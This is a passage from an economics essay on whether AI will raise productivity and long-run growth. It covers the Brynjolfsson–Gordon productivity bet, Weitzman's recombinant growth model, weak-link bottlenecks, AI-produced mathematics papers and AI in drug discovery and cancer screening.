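The study provides less evidence on whether recombination can sustain growth. The collapse in growth occurs in Teng's model, and he did not observe an industry without recombination. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, the novel ones also drew larger stock-market reactions and more citations from later patents. The more valuable drugs were therefore becoming rarer, much as Gordon would expect, as cheaper recombinations became more common.

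### Productivity since 2014 and the bet

Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected healthy productivity growth in the years after their book, but growth was weak for the rest of the 2010s. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson puts American labour productivity growth at about 1.5 per cent a year in that decade, roughly half its rate in the computer boom. The pandemic then pushed the figures up and back down, mostly, Syverson thinks, because it changed who was working. From mid-2022 productivity grew by about 2.2 per cent a year.

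That is well above the 1.20 per cent that Gordon forecast for 2015–40. But the forecast period has fourteen years left, and his forecast covers the whole economy, including government, where measured productivity grows slowly. The usual official figure covers only private business outside farming.

Brynjolfsson and Gordon have a bet on that official figure. Brynjolfsson wins if growth averages more than 1.8 per cent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. McAfee (2026), in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, recalls that Gordon thought this unlikely because growth had averaged only 1.1 per cent in the 2010s. This average is lower than Syverson's for the same decade, probably because of later revisions and different end dates. The stake is $400, and Brynjolfsson called the wager "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists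 are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

Brynjolfsson is ahead in the bet. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of productivity growth to 2.2 per cent a year between the end of 2019, when it dates the start of the current business cycle, and the end of 2025. Productivity then rose by 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), so growth has averaged about 2.2 per cent a year since the bet began. Brynjolfsson will win if it averages more than about 1 per cent a year from now until the end of 2029, unless later revisions change the record.

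A single quarter is a poor guide to productivity growth. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the latest quarter at an annual rate, which multiplies any quirk in three months of data by about four. Annual estimates also change. In early 2026 Brynjolfsson expected growth of about 2.7 per cent for 2025, but the official annual average was 2.1 per cent, as reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* (2026).

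Gordon had not changed his mind when he spoke to Marketplace in March 2025. He said AI would raise productivity, but "it's not going to be a revolution", because the share of work it could automate was too small. He added that he would be happy for the economy if AI surprised him. Brynjolfsson was more optimistic in a February 2026 *Financial Times* article, "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible", reported by Fortune (2026). He argued that the United States was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", but warned, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a new trend.

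### Why gains may show up late

The harvest metaphor comes from the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson developed with Daniel Rock and Syverson. To get much out of a general purpose technology, firms have to retrain staff and redesign how they work. If a firm pays employees to put up an office building, statisticians count the building as output. If it pays them to reorganise the firm around AI, statisticians count the wages as a cost and mostly record no new asset. The statistics therefore understate productivity at first. Years later the reorganised firm produces more, and because nobody recorded the earlier investment, the statistics overstate how fast productivity is rising. Syverson says the early understatement can last well over a decade.

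The accounting problem is real, but it makes the optimists' case hard to test, because they can read slow growth as a sign of investment and fast growth as the result of earlier investment. In a note about AI that Fortune quotes, Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote, "Maybe there is a J-curve effect", and added, "Maybe not." The bet is useful partly because it has an end date. If the results of earlier investment have begun to appear, some of the present growth rate reflects work that firms did years ago.

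### What lies behind the rise

Timing is the main difficulty in crediting AI with the faster productivity growth. The pickup began in mid-2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, when spending on AI was still small relative to the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that generative AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far and that the pickup probably reflects earlier causes, though they expect large effects eventually. McAfee reports that Rock instead thinks the statistics now reflect the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is too new to show up in them.

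Other candidates include the wave of new businesses and job changes that began during the pandemic, which Syverson mentions. Nicholas Bloom, who also measured research productivity, credits working from home, according to *America's productivity boom started before AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Bloom's explanation would suit the building-block view fairly well, since home working combined laptops, broadband and video calls that people already had. But home working spread because of the pandemic, and it has nothing to do with testing ideas faster.

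Some of the rise may not reflect better technology. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* (2026) notes that spending on AI infrastructure could be lifting GDP without AI making its users more productive. Firms can also run people and machines harder when demand is strong. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a San Francisco Fed measure designed to remove this effect, which shows labour productivity growing by just 0.2 per cent over a year. This estimate covers only one year and depends on how economists model effort, so it can't outweigh four years of faster growth, but it is a reason for caution about the headline rate.

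If AI were responsible, productivity should have picked up most in the industries that use it most. Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of its firms using AI. Sectors with more AI use did improve more, but the link was weak enough to be chance. Retail was the main exception, with a large improvement and little AI use. Excluding it makes the link more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector puts him on "thin statistical ice".

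Even if the rise were due entirely to AI, it might not last. The computer boom was stronger but still faded within a decade, and the present rise is only about four years old.

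## What AI changes in the model

We can't tell from four years of faster productivity growth how AI will affect growth over decades. Weitzman's model has definite implications, but they differ greatly depending on whether AI helps people propose combinations, test them or produce ordinary goods.

### More proposals

Once an economy has more seed ideas than it can afford to test, AI that only adds to the pile does almost nothing for growth. The success function from the earlier example, π(x) = bx/(1 + bx), makes it possible to calculate how fast the benefit disappears. Let R be the number of usable ideas that the research budget would buy if seed ideas were unlimited. With H seed ideas, the economy gets

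ΔA = R × H/(H + R)

If H equals R, the economy gets half of R, and AI that multiplies the seed ideas by ten raises this to 91 per cent of R. If H is already a hundred times R, the economy gets 99 per cent of R, and ten times as many seed ideas add less than 1 per cent.

More proposals can even slow growth if the new ones are worse than the old and researchers cannot tell them apart. Suppose AI doubles the number of seed ideas, but its ideas are half as likely to work as the old ones for the same spending. Researchers who spread their money evenly then get a quarter fewer usable ideas per dollar. With a weight of one third on capital, long-run growth falls from 2 per cent a year to about 1.65 per cent.

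### Cheaper tests and better candidates

AI raises long-run growth when it raises π′(0), the number of usable ideas per research dollar. In the worked example, a test cost $1 million and one pair in a hundred was usable, so a usable idea cost $100 million. AI could cut that to $50 million by halving the cost of a test or by doubling the share of tested pairs that are usable. Either change would double π′(0), which in Weitzman's long-run formula raises growth from 2 to about 3.2 per cent a year.

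When research yields twice as many ideas per dollar, growth doesn't double, because capital lags behind ideas. The economy invests fixed shares of its output in machines and research, so it ends up with half as much capital per idea. Output per idea falls by about a fifth, and the research budget falls by the same proportion relative to the stock of knowledge.

Few AI tools improve every part of a test. If designing a candidate accounts for a fifth of the cost of a test and AI makes design free, π′(0) rises by a quarter and growth goes from 2 to 2.3 per cent. Better design software can't reduce the cost any further, though it could still help by producing candidates more likely to work.

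### Machines that build more machines

A much larger change comes if AI replaces Weitzman's fixed workforce in ordinary production. Suppose that AI systems can do everything workers do, and that the economy builds them out of its own output. With M such systems in place of the workforce, production becomes

Y = K^(1/3) × (A × M)^(2/3)

Investment now increases both K and M, and doubling both doubles output even if nobody has a new idea. If the economy invests shares s_K and s_M of its output in the two, it settles down to a growth rate of

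g = s_K^(1/3) × (s_M × A)^(2/3)

for any given stock of knowledge. The stock of knowledge, A, dropped out of Weitzman's formula for long-run growth, but it appears in this one. Each extra 1 per cent of ideas raises the growth rate itself by about two-thirds of 1 per cent. The economy is still paying for research, so A keeps rising and growth keeps accelerating.

In the long run ideas and capital grow at the same rate, because the economy spends a fixed share of output on each. Each time they double, the growth rate rises by 59 per cent, so each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 20 years, the second would take 12.6 and the third 7.9, and output would become infinite after 54 years.

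A real economy would run short of energy or materials before it reached the end of that path. But the acceleration doesn't require any improvement in research. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review several growth models and likewise conclude that automating production alone would have dramatic effects, because machines could then replicate themselves.

### Scarce researchers and good guesses

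Automating research has little effect by itself in Weitzman's model, because the economy funds research from output, and a shortage of researchers never limits it.

If every test instead takes a fixed number of human hours, tests become more expensive as the economy grows, because wages rise with knowledge. A constant share of output then pays for the same number of tests each year, and the ideas they yield add a smaller and smaller percentage to the existing stock. Machines that did the testing at a steady price would restore the constant cost that Weitzman assumed, so in this respect his model describes automated research better than the research of 1998, when he published it.

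Because seed ideas in the model all look alike before testing, it also has no separate role for prediction, which real inventors depend on. Clancy's *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who compared the inventor to an examiner who sees only candidates who have already passed an earlier exam.

AI could make that first examination much stricter. Suppose one seed idea in a hundred is good, and a program passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad. Of a million seed ideas, 58,500 would pass, including 9,000 good ones, so about 15 per cent of tests would succeed instead of 1 per cent. If success rates rose this much in all research, long-run growth under Weitzman's formula would exceed 12 per cent a year. Nothing like that has happened, probably because such programs cover only a small part of research and experts were already rejecting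 most of the bad ideas. Prediction also makes extra combinations useful again, because researchers can pick the most promising entries from a longer list and test only those.

### Finding knowledge and searching combinations

Agrawal and colleagues model two things AI might improve separately, the first of which is access to knowledge. Each researcher can draw on A^φ of the world's A ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5 and the world has a million ideas, a researcher can use a thousand of them, or 0.1 per cent. If it has a hundred million, the researcher can use ten thousand, but that is only 0.01 per cent. Tools that find relevant papers raise φ. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of BenchSci, which extracts findings about laboratory compounds from millions of articles.

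The other is the ability to search combinations, which depends on a parameter θ. A researcher with A^φ ideas can form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations, and makes discoveries in proportion to (Z^θ − 1)/θ. If θ is positive, discoveries rise exponentially with the number of ideas a researcher can use. As θ approaches zero, the expression approaches the logarithm of Z, and discoveries rise only in proportion to that number. Tools like Atomwise, which predicts which molecules might make good drugs, raise θ.

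Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls back towards zero as knowledge grows, because the search eventually becomes too complex for any technology. A better search tool therefore leaves the economy with more knowledge but raises its growth rate only temporarily. Better access raises φ, which has a lasting effect on growth. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year and researchers never duplicate each other's work, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent.

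In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a tool that simply doubled every researcher's discoveries would also raise growth only temporarily. The closest equivalent in Weitzman's model, a doubling of π′(0), raises it permanently. The models differ because long-run growth in the first requires the number of researchers to keep growing. The long fall in research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors measured favours Agrawal and colleagues' model, so the permanent rise to 3.2 per cent is probably too optimistic.

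Their conclusion about search is less secure. If θ settled at any positive value, however small, growth would eventually rise without limit. They rule this out by assumption, partly because no reasonable growth model could accommodate it. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that the American patent office has more than 150,000 technology subclasses, and the number of ways to combine them has about 45,000 digits. But a program can find good combinations without examining them all. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without trying every possible fold.

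### Near and distant combinations

AI may also change which combinations firms pursue. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model how firms choose the distance between the ideas they combine. Combinations of distant ideas, such as using physics to study financial markets, succeed less often but add more to knowledge when they do. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until another firm's innovation displaces it.

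AI makes every combination more likely to succeed, especially distant ones, so firms at first try more distant combinations. But AI also helps their rivals and draws more firms into research. A distant discovery opens up more follow-up work for those rivals, which leaves the firm that made it less time to profit. In the baseline simulation, firms try the most distant combinations when AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks, then move back towards safer ones as AI does more. In a variant where distant discoveries are more valuable and help rivals more, this shift begins at about 25 per cent. Growth in knowledge also starts to fall in this variant once AI does about 70 per cent of the tasks.

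Bazzichi and colleagues chose the parameter values for illustration, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The turn back depends on the assumption that distant discoveries give rivals more to work with than near ones do. Without that assumption, more automation always pushes firms further out. Bazzichi and colleagues also describe models by the economist Joshua Gans in which the order is reversed. In those models, moderately capable AI favours work in familiar fields, and only very capable AI favours novelty.

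Their finding about the public interest depends less on the exact numbers. If the number of firms is fixed, firms choose combinations that are too close together whenever a typical discovery raises the stock of knowledge by less than 172 per cent, which is true of practically any real discovery. Firms do this because they worry about helping rivals, even though society benefits from what those rivals go on to find.

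### The steps that stay slow

Research has many steps, and AI may speed up only some of them. If AI eliminates nine months of a ten-month project, the remaining month limits the speed-up to tenfold. If it eliminates only five, the limit is twofold. Economists call the slow steps weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly, but only after a person has decided which matrix to invert.

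In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy follows a paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in explaining how weak links affect growth. He first imagines robots doing all the inventing. Each step up in technology takes twice as much effort as the last, but it lets the economy build ten times as many robots. If one step takes a century, the next takes twenty years and the one after that takes four. Weitzman's economy is exactly on the border of this kind of explosive growth, because its research budget grows only as fast as the number of new ideas it needs.

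Clancy then supposes that people must still do some essential tasks, and that machines take over 2.3 per cent of those tasks each year. After a century people do only a tenth of the original tasks, yet growth is no faster than at the start. The number of workers per remaining task rises only as fast as automation frees people from other tasks and the population grows. Growth therefore depends on the rate of automation, and the share of tasks already automated makes no difference until it reaches 100 per cent.

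Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use American data to estimate the effect of weak links. They calculate that 87 per cent of private-sector TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. The figures are preliminary, and they identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic".

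In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that explosive growth could come much sooner. In their model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. When they simulate an economy that fully automates software research and automates 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

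The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines take over the last weak links. Their slower projection extends seventy years of data from the whole private sector, while Davidson and colleagues base theirs on recent progress in AI. The longer record seems the safer guide to laboratories, factories and hospitals, where much of the work is physical, but recent progress is a better guide to software and mathematics.

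### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

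About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from the ones before. For those 325 or so papers, checking the proof takes almost no effort. For the other 400, people have to read the proofs themselves or first translate them into code.

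Human readers are already under strain in theoretical computer science. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, listed 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 for earlier editions. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

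Those rules make it harder again to submit a proposal, which is sensible when reviewing is the bottleneck. We can't infer from the number of submissions how many are good, and reviewers have to spend time on the bad ones too. Lean can check proofs for them, but they still have to judge which theorems matter, and other researchers still have to understand a result before they can build on it.

### Laboratories and clinics

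In the natural sciences, AI seems to have increased output more than variety. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied papers from 1980 to 2025. They found, as Bazzichi and colleagues report, that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63 per cent. The first figure probably overstates what AI does for a given scientist, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it. The narrowing is small but consistent with the worry that AI draws research towards fields that already have plenty of data.

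AlphaFold2 had the opposite effect. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2026), in *How artificial intelligence shapes science*, found that its release increased basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures. The difference may arise because AlphaFold2 supplied information that was missing for neglected proteins, whereas many other tools work best where information is already abundant.

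More research on a protein still leaves much work to do before there is a treatment. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence that AI speeds up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and in firms with enough expertise to screen out its false positives. The remaining drug candidates must then be tested in patients.

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how long such tests can take. The software reads a scan in moments, but the trial began in 2021 and its full results appeared only in January 2026 (Gommers et al., *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*). Among about 106,000 women, screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

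The researchers had to wait about two years, until the women's next screening was due, to count those cancers. Faster computers can't shorten that wait, and testing a new version of the software would require it again. Doctors could judge new versions much sooner by counting the cancers found at screening, but some of those would never have caused harm.
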